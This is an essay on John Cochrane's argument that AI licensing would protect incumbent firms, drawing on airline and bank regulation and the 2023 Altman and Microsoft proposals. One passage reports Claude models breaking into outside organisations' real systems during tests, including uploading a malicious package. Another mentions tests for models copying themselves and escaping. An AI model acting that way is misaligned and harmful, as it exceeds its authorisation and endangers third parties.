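# John Cochrane on regulatory capture and the licensing of AI companies

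## Cochrane's argument that AI rules would protect the largest firms

Regulatory capture happens when an industry steers its regulator, typically to keep competitors out. Economists have studied it since the early 1970s, mostly in older industries such as airlines and banks. Since 2024 the economist John Cochrane has applied the idea to artificial intelligence. He argues that government rules imposed on AI before anyone knows what harm it does would protect the largest AI companies from smaller rivals. Some of those companies have asked for regulation themselves. People who believe in capture see this as a warning sign, though others think the companies are being candid.

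Cochrane is a finance economist and a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University. He also writes the blog The Grumpy Economist. He spent thirty years at the University of Chicago before moving to Hoover in 2015 (curriculum vitae, Cochrane 2023).

### Where the idea of capture comes from

In the introductory textbook account, governments regulate to correct market failures, such as a factory polluting a river. Public-choice theory, which treats officials, voters and firms as pursuing their own interests in politics, drops the assumption that governments step in for the public's sake. The Chicago economist George Stigler worked out what this means for regulated industries in "The Theory of Economic Regulation". *Who Will Regulate The Regulators*, an episode of the podcast Capitalisn't for the paper's fiftieth anniversary, traces the theory of regulatory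 capture to Stigler's paper.

Regulators can come to favor established firms without bribery or bad faith, mostly because each firm has far more at stake in a rule than each customer does. Suppose a rule that keeps new firms out of a market lets five established firms raise their prices, at a cost of two dollars a year to each of 100 million customers. The five firms collect $200 million a year, or $40 million each. Each will spend a few million on lawyers and lobbyists to keep the rule. No customer will give up an afternoon over two dollars, and most will never hear of the rule. The regulator therefore hears mainly from the firms, and also depends on them for political support and for the technical knowledge needed to write rules.

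Even Stigler's admirers disagree about how much follows from this. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) calls the evidence of political distortion overwhelming and the temptation to conclude that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses understandable. It rejects that conclusion, however, because it holds in some cases and fails in others. On its reading, Stigler made regulation a subject for political analysis and left open how societies should shape their markets. Anyone who uses capture theory against a particular rule therefore still has to show that capture is likely in that case and would do more harm than the rule prevents.

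### The 2024 essay

Cochrane's essay "AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax" appeared in 2024 in a Stanford collection on AI and democracy. Stanford HAI's page on the collection, *The Digitalist Papers*, gives the essay's thesis as "it is AI regulation, not AI, that threatens democracy". Cochrane devotes more of the essay to forecasting than to regulatory capture. He argues that nobody foresaw the social consequences of movable type, the steam engine or the internet, so nobody will foresee those of AI. He adds that societies that banned things out of fear have suffered for it, as when China's emperors ended ocean voyages in 1430 and left the seas to the Europeans. Another large part of the essay concerns censorship. Cochrane argues that a chatbot is a means of communication, and that a government that regulates communication ends up deciding what people may tell each other.

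Cochrane begins his passage on capture, which Sooran quotes at length in *Cochrane's Law*, by dismissing the textbook account of regulation. He writes that scholars gave it up half a century ago because it explains almost none of the laws that governments pass. Instead, they found limited information, unintended consequences and capture.

Planners lack the information that prices convey. A price reflects what many buyers and sellers know about their own wants and costs, and no agency can collect all of that by asking. Planners know even less about a new technology. An official who must weigh a model's benefits against its risks before release would need to know what people will use it for, which even the developer doesn't know.

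Rules also have effects their makers did not want, and Cochrane gives several examples elsewhere in the essay. Most of Europe banned hydraulic fracturing and then bought its gas from Russia. Regulators in the 1970s stifled nuclear power over small radiation exposures, and he thinks this made today's climate problem much worse.

Cochrane credits Stigler and James Buchanan, a founder of public-choice theory, with the finding that industries use regulation "to get protection from competition, and to stifle newcomers and innovators". In return, the industries offer political support and jobs for former officials. As evidence he cites the deregulation of telephones, airlines, broadcasting and trucking, which he says did not bring the predicted harm to consumers. He says Big Tech is already "using AI safety fear to try again to squash open source and startups", and to defend its profits on expensive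 software ideas that others can easily copy.

"Open source" here covers what the AI industry more often calls open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They threaten companies that sell access to their own models, because customers can run the free ones instead. Cochrane names no company or bill in his sentence, so a reader cannot check it against a particular case. A columnist for The Economist made much the same charge in *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape*, writing that the giants want to hold back open-source competitors. The column opens in the offices of the AI company Anthropic, where its co-founder Jack Clark had compared controlling harmful AI to a failed 1946 plan to put atomic weapons under the United Nations.

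Cochrane runs his three complaints together, but they are separate problems that need different remedies. An honest regulator free of company influence would still lack information, and a perfectly informed one could still serve the industry. Cochrane advises waiting to regulate until experience has shown what the problems are. Waiting would give regulators better information, but it would not obviously prevent capture. An agency founded ten years from now on excellent data would face the same few firms, which might well be richer by then and would have the same stake in its decisions.

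Cochrane comes close to making a better link between capture and the case against early rules in a later interview, where he says that vague fears can be "the public face of rent-seeking protection". Rent-seeking means pursuing income through political favour instead of by making something people will pay for. Outsiders can check whether a rule fits a harm that is on record, but when the harm is a conjecture, almost any rule can pass as a precaution, including one that a company wants for other reasons.

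### The 2026 statement and the fixed-cost motive

That interview came out of a quarrel among economists. On 13 July 2026, the organisers of a joint statement on AI announced in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) that more than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Two days later Axios (2026) put the number at about 2,000 and printed the three-paragraph text. The signatories write that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy faster than the Industrial Revolution did, with large-scale job displacement among the risks. They say economists, policymakers and technology leaders must therefore act now to understand AI and build the institutions "needed to steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society". Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that the chief economists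 of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. One of the organisers, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, was on leave at Anthropic.

Cochrane wrote "You must be kidding" on X, adding that he was glad no policymaker had steered the steam engine. Others had milder doubts, including Smith (2026), who asked in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* what actions the statement meant. The following week, Cochrane set out his objections on the podcast of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, in an episode that Bourne introduced in *That Economists' Statement About AI*.

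Much of the conversation is about jobs, and when Cochrane talks there about government protection, he often means protecting an older trade from a newer technology company, such as taxi firms from Uber, then Uber drivers from Waymo's driverless cars. A rule that shields human drivers hurts a large AI company as much as a small one, so these cases don't support the claim that large AI companies will use regulation against small ones.

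That claim comes up when the host, Ryan Bourne, asks why people at AI companies would sign such a statement. Cochrane offers two motives. The first is that companies that make no money need investors, and talk of AI's immense power helps to attract them. The second concerns what the companies have already spent.

An AI model has an enormous fixed cost, which the firm pays once however much it sells, and a low marginal cost, which is what it pays to serve one more customer. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on a model (Cochrane's round figure) and expects it to answer a trillion queries. To recover the money, it must charge ten cents a query on top of the running cost. A rival that builds on the same ideas for $1 billion needs to add only a tenth of a cent. The rival can therefore undercut any price that would repay the $100 billion, and once several such rivals are in the market, competition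 pushes the price down towards the running cost.

Companies also have little time to earn money from a model, which Cochrane says has "a half-life of about six months". If that means its earnings halve every six months, a model makes half of its lifetime income in the first six months and three-quarters in the first year. A rule that held imitators back for only six months could then protect up to half of that income. Cochrane doesn't make this calculation, and he gave his figures loosely in conversation, but it shows why a company might think even a short delay worth lobbying for.

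This is a fairly weak explanation of why people signed the statement. The statement contains no specific rule, let alone one that would keep anybody out, and a wish to impress investors or honest worry would explain a signature just as well. Cochrane himself says only that he is a little sceptical.

The same facts can also count against Cochrane's position. If imitators can take most of the return on an investment, companies will invest too little. Economists usually consider this a market failure, and it is the standard argument for patents. Cochrane begins to answer it in his 2024 essay by pointing to the seventy-five years of copyright in Mickey Mouse, far more protection than any such argument could justify.

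### From motive to means

An established firm, or incumbent, gains from regulation only if the rule burdens new firms more than it burdens the incumbent. Economists call such a rule a barrier to entry, which is a cost or requirement that a new firm must overcome to compete. On the podcast, it is Bourne who makes this part of the argument, saying that government approval of AI models would close off competition to the benefit of existing companies.

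A cost that is the same for every firm weighs most on the smallest. If a safety review costs $10 million, that is 0.01% of spending for a developer that spends $100 billion, and a fifth of everything a start-up with $50 million has. A licensing regime, in which a firm needs government permission to build or release a product, could have this effect. Bourne says that at least two of the signatories favour something like it, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a licensing agency to the Senate in 2023.

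Some licensing conditions would burden open-weight developers most, whatever their size. A company that runs its model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it and switch it off if something goes wrong, but a developer can't do either once the model is on thousands of other people's computers.

A rule that applied only to developers above a certain level of spending would have the opposite effect. It would fall on the incumbents alone, and they should oppose it if the fixed-cost motive is the real one. Observers therefore learn very little from a large company's support for "regulation" unless they know which rules it supports and which it opposes.

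Licensing delays can both hurt and help incumbents. A firm that must wait three months for a licence loses a good part of its new model's short life. But if every new model has to wait, the incumbents' existing models keep their value for longer.

Two of Cochrane's remarks on the podcast count against his argument that AI rules would shield the largest firms from competition, though he makes them for other purposes. He says AI may allow companies to be much smaller because it could take over their legal and compliance work. If it does, it would also reduce the cost that is supposed to keep small companies out. He also says America can slow AI down at home but not in China. A domestic licence does little to protect an American incumbent from a Chinese open-weight model unless the government also keeps that model out of the country.

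One can accept everything Cochrane says about the companies' motives and still want regulation. Noah (2026), writing in the left-leaning New Republic, thinks Donald Trump is a fool for saying that no regulation is needed. His article, *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. A public-choice economist would ask where else the government would get its information. This is a real difficulty, but better-staffed agencies and outside researchers could reduce it.

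### The market-failure test and the break-ins of 2026

Cochrane is annoyed by the statement partly as an economist. He says on the podcast that economics has a procedure for deciding whether to regulate, and that the signatories ignored it. Economists presume that markets work, so anyone who wants to regulate should document a market failure, show how the rule would fix it, and consider how regulators fail. A market failure is a case in which free exchange gives a worse result than is attainable, for example because it harms third parties. Cochrane complains that nobody has identified a market failure in AI beyond saying that "it could do something".

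This is a strong objection to the statement as written. The only risk the signatories name is job displacement, and a lost job, however painful, is not in itself a market failure. The automated loom cut English weavers' wages, for example, but gave everyone else cheap clothes. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate who signed, replied on X that the pursuit of artificial general intelligence is an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work, and that steering AI must therefore come first. He may be right about the agenda, but his reply describes a bad outcome without identifying the market failure that Cochrane had asked about.

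Harm to third parties is a much better answer. "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The outsiders put at risk had no agreement with Anthropic and no say in how it ran its tests. Economists call this an externality, and these documented cases meet the first demand of Cochrane's test.

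The other two demands are harder to meet. Breaking into computers is already illegal in most countries, and if victims can sue and collect damages, a developer has a reason to be careful without any new rule. Liability works badly, though, when the victim cannot tell who broke in or when the damage is more than the developer could pay. Requiring a licence to release a model would have done little about a mistake in the developer's own testing set-up. A requirement to seal such tests off from the internet, and to report any escape, would address the problem directly, and a small company could probably afford it. The break-ins make a good case for a narrow rule of that kind and a much weaker one for the approval regime that Cochrane attacks.

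Anthropic made its first disclosure on 30 July, after the podcast, but Cochrane's general position, that governments should deal with dangers as they appear, covers the case. He tells Bourne that aeroplanes were dangerous at first, and nobody required a regulator to tell Orville Wright how to set the flaps. In the essay he asks whether a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rule book for the Boeing 737 without killing air travel. *AI, Society, and Democracy*, a post on the Volokh Conspiracy legal blog by a writer "somewhat more worried" than Cochrane, reprints the essay's conclusion. There he grants that AI is "not perfectly safe" and relies on competition, the rule of law and strong institutions to "detect and remedy problems as they occur". He wants a government "of rights, not of permissions", a phrase aimed at discretionary regulation, in which officials judge case by case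 instead of applying a rule known in advance.

This answer assumes that the first harms will be small enough to learn from. An air crash is terrible for the people on board, but everyone sees it, investigators can find the cause, and later aircraft fly without the fault. The break-ins fit that pattern fairly well, since they came to light and Anthropic could trace how they happened, although the public had to rely largely on the company's account. A harm that spreads before anyone notices it, or that nobody can undo, would not fit.

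Another difficulty is that AI may leave less time to learn from mistakes. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement, Korinek says that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". He is talking about the economy, but the point applies at least as well to accidents. Cochrane's assurance that there has always been enough time comes from technologies that spread slowly.

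A commenter replying to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the heading *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*, agrees that governments would regulate AI badly. The commenter therefore prefers an international pause in AI development, which would require less technical competence from officials, and also thinks Cochrane doesn't take the risk of human extinction seriously enough. A pause would leave officials fewer decisions for companies to influence. By Cochrane's reasoning about fixed costs, however, it would also prolong the commercial life of models already on sale, which their owners might welcome.

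Cochrane's own essay contains the most awkward case for his assumption. He believes that the Covid-19 pandemic almost certainly began with a virus engineered by humans, and he concludes that gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, "was the one needing regulating". The origin of the virus remains disputed. Cochrane tells the story to show that regulators had worried about the wrong thing, genetically modified maize. But if he is right about the virus, the first great accident of gain-of-function research killed millions of people, and a rule written afterwards could not have saved them.

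## Airline licences and bank supervision: the earlier cases

The closest precedent for licensing the release of AI models is airline licensing. For forty years, nobody could start a major airline in the United States without permission from a federal agency. In his 2024 essay, Cochrane cites the end of that system as evidence that regulation had protected companies more than customers.

### The Civil Aeronautics Board

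Congress created the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1938. Its five members, appointed by the president, decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Existing airlines had wanted such a body. According to the Cato Institute, an executive told Congress that year that the airlines needed protection from "destructive competition".

A new airline needed a certificate from the Board. According to *Civil Aeronautics Board*, an online encyclopedia entry, the applicant had by law to be "fit, willing and able" to fly, and "public necessity and convenience" had to require the service. The second condition let the Board reject a competent applicant with sound aircraft because it thought the existing airlines were enough.

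After the Second World War the Board let in some small airlines to serve minor towns. But Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, reported that in thirty-three years the Board had not allowed a single new trunk line, the industry's term for a major carrier. Even existing airlines struggled to change their routes. Alfred Kahn, an economist who chaired the Board in the late 1970s and helped to dismantle it, recalls in *Is it Time to Re‐regulate the Airline Industry?* that for almost six years the Board refused, as a matter of policy, to hear any application for a route change.

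Stigler argued that an industry with political influence would prefer control over entry to cash, because newcomers would turn up to share the cash. By his figures, quotas on imported oil cost American consumers $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the oil industry just as much. He found entry restricted in other industries too. The federal agency that insures bank deposits had used its power to cut the rate of new bank openings by 60 percent. Truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for new licences, while the number of licensed carriers kept falling.

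One of Stigler's findings counts against the idea that regulation favours the largest firms. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of the oil they used each day, while the largest could import only 3.8 percent. He thought small firms generally had more influence under regulation than in an open market. But the small refineries were already in the business, and the quotas did not help anyone who wanted to enter it.

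Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, estimated that domestic fares were up to 50 to 100 percent higher than they would have been without the Board's protection of the airlines. The Board had no power over airlines that flew only within one state, and those in California charged much less, which gave economists a good comparison.

The airlines kept little of this money. Kahn gives the trunk carriers' average return on equity in the early 1970s as 3 percent. They could not compete on price, so they competed by adding flights, and flew many half-empty planes. A regulator can therefore harm customers a lot without making the protected firms rich.

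In 1978 Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act, which phased out the Board's control of routes and fares. New airlines entered quickly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, later counted an average of 2.2 competitors per market in 1980 and 3.5 in 2005. Over the same period the median fare fell by almost 40 percent after inflation, though by less on short and little-used routes. Deregulation doesn't explain all of the fall, since jets had been making flying cheaper for years before the Act.

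The 1978 act is a problem for the strongest version of capture theory, because Congress passed it over the early objections of most large airlines. *Capturing Regulatory Reality*, a re-examination of Stigler's paper, criticises him for suggesting "nearly an iron law of business control". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his paper.

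By the 1970s the Board had no role in safety. It had written the air safety rules in its early years, but in 1958 Congress gave that job to what is now the Federal Aviation Administration, which kept its powers after 1978. The airline case is therefore strong evidence against requiring a company to show that the market needs it before it gets a licence, but much weaker evidence against requiring it to show that its product is safe, which is what people who want to license AI usually have in mind. Banks are the better comparison for a regime whose official purpose is safety.

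### Guarantees, supervisors and the Dodd-Frank Act

In *Toward a Run-free Financial System*, Cochrane (2014) describes the 2008 financial crisis as a run. A run starts when people who can demand their money back at any time suspect that a bank may fail. Whoever withdraws first gets paid in full, so everyone hurries, and a bank that has put the money into mortgages can't pay them all. In 2008 the run began among investment banks and similar firms that borrowed overnight. For every thirty dollars they had invested, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had to borrow twenty-nine again each day.

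Governments stop runs by guaranteeing banks' debts, but the guarantee encourages banks to take risks. Suppose a bank has $3 of its owners' money and $97 of insured deposits, and makes a bet with equal odds of winning or losing $10. If it wins, the owners gain $10. If it loses, they lose their $3 and the insurer pays the other $7. On average, the bet makes no money overall, but the owners gain $3.50 and the insurer loses $3.50. The depositors have no reason to object, since they get their money either way.

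The government sends supervisors to restrain banks' risk-taking, and the banks look for ways round them. When regulators capped the interest that banks could pay on deposits, financiers invented money market funds, which paid more and were just as open to runs. After each crisis the government guarantees more debts and hires more supervisors. Cochrane compares this to the old lady who swallowed a spider to catch a fly. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American response to the 2008 financial crisis, runs to 2,300 pages. In his 2013 talk *Financial Reform in 12 Minutes*, Cochrane called it a dramatic expansion of the structure that had already failed.

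Cochrane thinks this structure would protect large banks even if every supervisor were honest. A government that can't let a bank fail can't let it lose much money either, so it has reason to fear a new competitor that takes the bank's customers. Compliance also favours established banks, because a newcomer needs a big compliance department and good relations with regulators before it can compete. *10 years later, any safer?*, a 2018 paper by Cochrane, says bankers know that the rules are "an excellent barrier to entry".

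Vague rules make those relations more valuable. Dodd-Frank lets a council of regulators designate a company as systemically important, which brings it under closer supervision. Cochrane (2015) argues in *The Rule of Law in the Regulatory State* that the act never defines "systemic", so a designation is nearly impossible to fight. He overstates the difficulty, since the insurer MetLife challenged its designation, complaining that it had not seen all the evidence, and a federal judge struck the designation down in March 2016. For banks, the act set a numerical threshold, and those with $50 billion in assets came under the stricter standards automatically.

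The Federal Reserve's stress tests are a better example. They check whether large banks could survive an imagined slump, and Fed staff make up new scenarios each time. When Citigroup failed the test in March 2014, newspapers reported that its chief executive had misjudged his relationship with the regulators, and that a "subjective" part of the test, covering such things as how a bank manages its technology, had grown in importance. Cochrane commented, "You don't need a 'relationship' to pass a driver's license test." A large bank can afford to cultivate a relationship, and it can also hire the examiners. He says banks were already making the stress-test staff generous job offers.

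He also concedes that the Federal Reserve has a good reason to keep the scenarios secret, because a bank that knew them would arrange its books to pass. An agency that tested AI models before release would have the same problem, since a developer who knew the questions could train the model to answer them.

### Protection in return for obedience

Cochrane says in the 2015 essay that this is not capture, although it looks like it. In Stigler's account, as Cochrane describes it, regulators and businessmen play golf together and the businessmen have the upper hand. That doesn't fit an industry that pays billions of dollars to settle government cases against it.

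Cochrane sees a two-way bargain. A few large companies in each industry get protection from competitors. In return, they support the regulator and the administration, hire or build where the government wants, and keep quiet about what they dislike. A company that doesn't comply risks ruin. Two years later, he put it more bluntly in *Law and the Regulatory State*: "Capture is now going the other way."

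Cochrane's clearest example comes from health insurance. California's new public insurance exchange refused to let United Health sell policies on it. The exchange's director said that insurers who had "sat on the sidelines" at the start should not undercut those who had joined. Cochrane notes that the director said nothing about whether United Health could serve its customers. The decision protected incumbents from a rival and rewarded them for their loyalty.

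Later events weakened another of Cochrane's examples. The rating agency S&P embarrassed the Obama administration by downgrading American government debt, and later paid about $1.4 billion to settle charges over its pre-crisis ratings. Cochrane asked whether it was a coincidence that Moody's, which had given the same ratings, paid nothing. Moody's then agreed to pay $864 million in January 2017, while Obama was still in office.

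Bankers' behaviour fits both explanations. National Review reprints a passage from The Economist saying that most bankers would do anything to avoid commenting on their regulators, partly for fear of retribution. A few also saw a chance to gain an edge, because they could bear the costs of Dodd-Frank better than smaller or newer banks. An outsider can't easily tell whether a bank is quiet because it likes the rules or because it is afraid. The 2024 essay returns to capture in Stigler's sense, with companies seeking the rules, but the bargain may be the better guide to the controls that the US government placed on AI releases in 2026.

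In the 2015 essay, Cochrane calls abolishing regulation too easy an answer and offers eleven questions for judging a regulation. The most important is whether it works as a rule or leaves the decision to an official's discretion. A requirement that buildings stand six feet from the property line is a rule, even if a silly one, while a ban on "abusive practices" means whatever the official wants it to mean. A related question is whether a company that follows the rule book may go ahead or must ask permission first. He also asks whether an ordinary person can understand the text without hiring a former official, whether the accused can see the evidence, and whether they can appeal to anyone outside the agency.

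The Civil Aeronautics Board fails on most of these counts, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does better. Cochrane, a private pilot, finds many of the FAA's rules silly but credits it with a culture in which the plain text of the rules counts. The FAA must also approve every new airliner design before an airline can fly it, so having to ask permission can't be the whole problem. Much depends on how clear the standard is and how quickly the agency answers.

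Cochrane proposes that an agency should lose its right to refuse if it has not decided within six months. This rule would have ended the Board's six-year silence, but it would also lead an understaffed agency to approve dangerous products by default. Even six months would be a costly wait for an AI model with the short commercial life that Cochrane describes.

### Equity in place of supervision

Cochrane had admitted a year earlier, in the 2014 chapter, that clear rules are not enough for banks, because banks find ways around any rule as soon as regulators write it. As long as the government guarantees banks' debts, he says, a large number of supervisors with wide discretion is "a logical necessity". He would rather remove the need for the guarantee.

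Cochrane accepts that banking has a market failure. When one lender pulls money out of a shaky bank, the bank moves closer to bankruptcy and every other lender has more reason to run. He says even dedicated free-market economists "must countenance some form of regulation" for this problem.

Shares do not cause runs, because a shareholder who loses faith in a company can sell to somebody else but can't demand money from the company. Technology shares collapsed in 2000 and investors lost a great deal, but no financial crisis followed. Cochrane would therefore have banks fund risky lending mainly with equity, meaning money from shareholders and retained profits, plus some long-term debt. Money that customers can withdraw on demand would go into short-term government debt. Equity also makes losses easier to absorb. A bank with $100 of assets and $2 of equity that loses $1 must sell about half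 its assets to restore its old ratio. If it had started with $50 of equity, it would need to sell only $1 worth.

He proposes a tax on short-term debt to push banks this way. He set the rate at ten cents a year per dollar of debt in the 2013 talk and five cents in the 2014 chapter. This is a Pigouvian tax, which makes people pay for harm they cause to others. Firms that badly need short-term debt could still use it. He wants the tax to be simple and uniform, partly because he expects banks to capture anything more complicated.

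Banks resist using more equity because debt is cheap for them. They can deduct interest from their taxes but not dividends, and lenders who expect a government rescue accept low rates. In the 2018 paper's example, a guarantee lets a bank borrow at 2 percent when it would otherwise pay 6. Bankers say shareholders want 15 percent. Cochrane replies that shareholders want that much because the bank has borrowed so heavily. If it has ten dollars of assets for each dollar of equity, a 5 percent fall in the assets costs shareholders half their money. Shares in a bank without debt would be far safer, and he suggests they might need to pay only 4 percent.

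In rough numbers, a bank that raises a tenth of its money from shareholders at 15 percent and borrows the rest at 2 percent pays 3.3 percent on average, and moving entirely to equity would cost it 0.7 percentage points more. The five-cent tax would raise the cost of short-term debt from 2 percent to 7 percent, making equity cheaper.

Some economists think banks need run-prone debt. Douglas Diamond and Raghuram Rajan argue that lenders who can withdraw their money at any moment watch managers closely. Cochrane answers that insured depositors don't watch anyone, and that companies use overnight loans mostly as a place to keep cash. He seems to be right about large banks, though less clearly about small ones that lend to local businesses they know well.

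The proposal meets the test Cochrane set for AI regulation in 2026 because it names a market failure, offers a rule that addresses it, and takes into account that regulators may be bad.

### What the banks did

In *George Stigler on His Head* (2018), Prasad Krishnamurthy, a law professor at Berkeley, says that laws passed just after a financial crisis are an exception to Stigler's rule, because public anger lets Congress impose real costs on powerful banks. He says the banks then gradually weaken the law once the public loses interest. If large banks valued Dodd-Frank as a barrier to entry, one would expect them to defend it. In May 2018 President Trump signed an act that freed banks with between $50 billion and $250 billion in assets from Dodd-Frank's stricter standards. Regulators were also planning to loosen the Volcker Rule, which restricts the largest banks' trading on their own account.

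The 2018 act fits Cochrane's argument poorly. The six largest banks all had more than $250 billion in assets, so the relief went to their nearest competitors, which is not what the largest banks would have wanted from a Congress they had captured. Still, a bank can lobby for lighter regulation while benefiting from barriers that keep newcomers out.

The number of new banks is a more direct test of the barrier theory. Before the crisis more than 100 opened in a typical year, but after 2010 only about three a year did. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated that low interest rates and a weak economy would have caused at least three-quarters of the fall even without any new regulation. Regulation could account for some of the rest.

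Krishnamurthy also doubts that protecting incumbents is always bad. From the 1930s to the 1970s, limits on competition kept American banks profitable, which he thinks helped to keep them safe. A bank with a valuable privilege has something to lose from gambling and a reason to report outsiders who break the rules. On this view, customers paid higher prices partly in exchange for stability. The same argument could apply to AI companies, which might take more care if they had fewer rivals, though their customers would pay higher prices, as airline passengers did.

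In *John Cochrane’s Witch Hunt for Witch Hunters*, William Black (2014), a lawyer who helped regulate American savings banks in the 1980s, accuses Cochrane of ignoring the accounting fraud that, in Black's view, inflated the housing bubble. Black (2016), in *Cochrane Proposes “Restoring the Rule of Law” by Letting CEOs Defraud*, blames the crisis on deregulation, weak supervision and a failure to prosecute. Lenders inflated property appraisals, made loans without checking incomes, and sold the loans on with false assurances. Black says that prosecutors charged no senior bankers with leading these frauds, although they had convicted hundreds of executives after the savings bank failures.

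Cochrane answers part of this in his 2014 chapter, where he says that the source of a bank's losses doesn't matter because losses become a crisis only if lenders can run. But he also says that accounting scandals or frauds set off most runs, so honest books matter more than his argument allows. Equity would have limited the damage to everyone else, but it wouldn't have stopped managers from cheating their own shareholders.

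The lack of prosecutions also weakens Cochrane's claim that a "constant stream of CEO show trials" keeps companies obedient. If Black is right, shareholders paid the settlements and the executives escaped prosecution, which looks more like traditional regulatory capture than tyranny. Black is unfair, though, to say that Cochrane wants executives to defraud with impunity. In his 2015 essay, Cochrane asks for knowable rules, access to the evidence and a right of appeal, and a guilty banker could still lose a case with all of those protections.

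Black (2017), in *John Cochrane Loves the Rule of Law (Some Exceptions Apply)*, finds very little evidence that the Obama administration used regulators against its opponents. Cochrane's main example is Lois Lerner, a tax official whom he accuses of holding up applications from conservative groups. Black replies that the Justice Department repeatedly found no evidence to support prosecuting her. This is a fair criticism of Cochrane's evidence, although he had written in 2015 that "We're not there yet" and was mostly warning about what such powers would allow. Black also asks why Cochrane was so quiet about Donald Trump, who had suggested that the government revoke the licences of media companies that criticised him. This is a good question about Cochrane's consistency, but Trump's threat is also the kind of thing his essay had warned about.

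## The 2023 proposals to license AI developers

In 2023, leaders of OpenAI and Microsoft asked Congress for a licensing regime for AI developers. Cochrane's 2024 essay does not mention them, but their proposals are specific enough to test the charge that large companies use safety concerns to keep competitors out.

### What Altman and Microsoft asked for

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, six months after his company released ChatGPT. The official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what rules they would write. Altman said he would create an agency to license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke licences. Under his proposal, a model would have to pass safety tests before release, such as whether it could copy itself and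 escape onto the internet, and independent experts would audit the results. When Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to run this, Altman said he loved his current job and offered to send the names of qualified people.

Altman told another senator that he had in mind a licence for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, and not for what models could do in 2023. His written request was milder. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements". Registration is milder because a company only has to tell the government what it is doing, without waiting for an answer as it would for a licence.

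Six days after the hearing, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a post by Altman and two colleagues. It proposed an international authority, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect the most powerful AI projects. Companies and open-source projects below "a significant capability threshold" would be exempt from this oversight, including "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits".

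The post also raises the idea of an agreement to limit how much frontier AI capability may grow each year. An economist of Stigler's school would notice that competitors who agreed to improve their products more slowly would normally risk an antitrust case, so they would need government backing. Such a limit might well be good for safety, but like a pause in development, it would also suit a company with the fixed-cost motive that Cochrane describes.

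Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, endorsed Altman's call on 25 May. In its blueprint, it also proposed licences for the data centres that run the most capable models. Its president, Brad Smith, appeared before the same Senate subcommittee in September, after Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had published their own licensing framework. In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) supported their framework. Quartz (2023) reported that at the hearing he compared the licence to a driver's licence: "You can't drive a car until you get a license."

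The comparison with a driving test makes the proposal look better than it is. A driving test is cheap and much the same for everyone, and the examiner can't fail a good driver because there are already enough cars on the road, whereas the Civil Aeronautics Board could reject a new airline on those grounds. Cochrane had used the driving test as his example of an exam that nobody needs a "relationship" to pass. But in 2023 nobody knew how to write such a test for an AI model. Microsoft says in its blueprint that it sometimes learned the outer limits of a model's abilities only by releasing it to some users. An examiner would therefore have to rely heavily on judgement, which is what Cochrane objects to.

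Smith's proposal was also broader than Altman's. He wanted licensing to apply to "the model or the application", and in his opening statement he asked for licences for high-risk uses as well as for advanced models (Miller 2023, *Transcript*). A ten-person company that built a medical tool on somebody else's model might then need a licence. But Smith told GeekWire that a regime open in effect to only a few companies would be "a huge step backwards".

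### Who draws the line, and whether it moves

The effect of licensing would depend almost entirely on the threshold for requiring a license, and the proposals give little detail about it. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest measure would be compute, the amount of computing power that goes into a model. He preferred a list of capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents, but left the choice to Congress. Microsoft wanted to start with compute and switch to capabilities "in short order".

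A compute threshold and a capability threshold can cover different companies. In Cochrane's account, an incumbent worries about the imitator who gets much the same model for a hundredth of the cost. A compute threshold may miss this imitator, who uses far less computing power. A capability threshold would cover the imitator once its model was good enough, and a model good enough to take the incumbent's customers might well meet the threshold. There is a sound safety reason to prefer a capability threshold, since a model that helps someone make a virus is just as dangerous if it was cheap to train. The better threshold for safety may therefore also be the better one for incumbents, so we can't infer people's motives from their preference for it.

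A capability threshold also makes it hard for developers to plan. Altman wanted licences for developing models as well as for releasing them, but developers can't be sure what a model will be able to do until they have trained it.

Microsoft promised to share its "specialized knowledge" to help governments define the threshold. Altman suggested in his written testimony that a broad range of experts and organisations should keep the safety standards up to date. Blumenthal warned at the May hearing that company scientists would "run circles around" any new agency that lacked scientific expertise. The companies best placed to advise on the threshold would also be the ones it covered or exempted.

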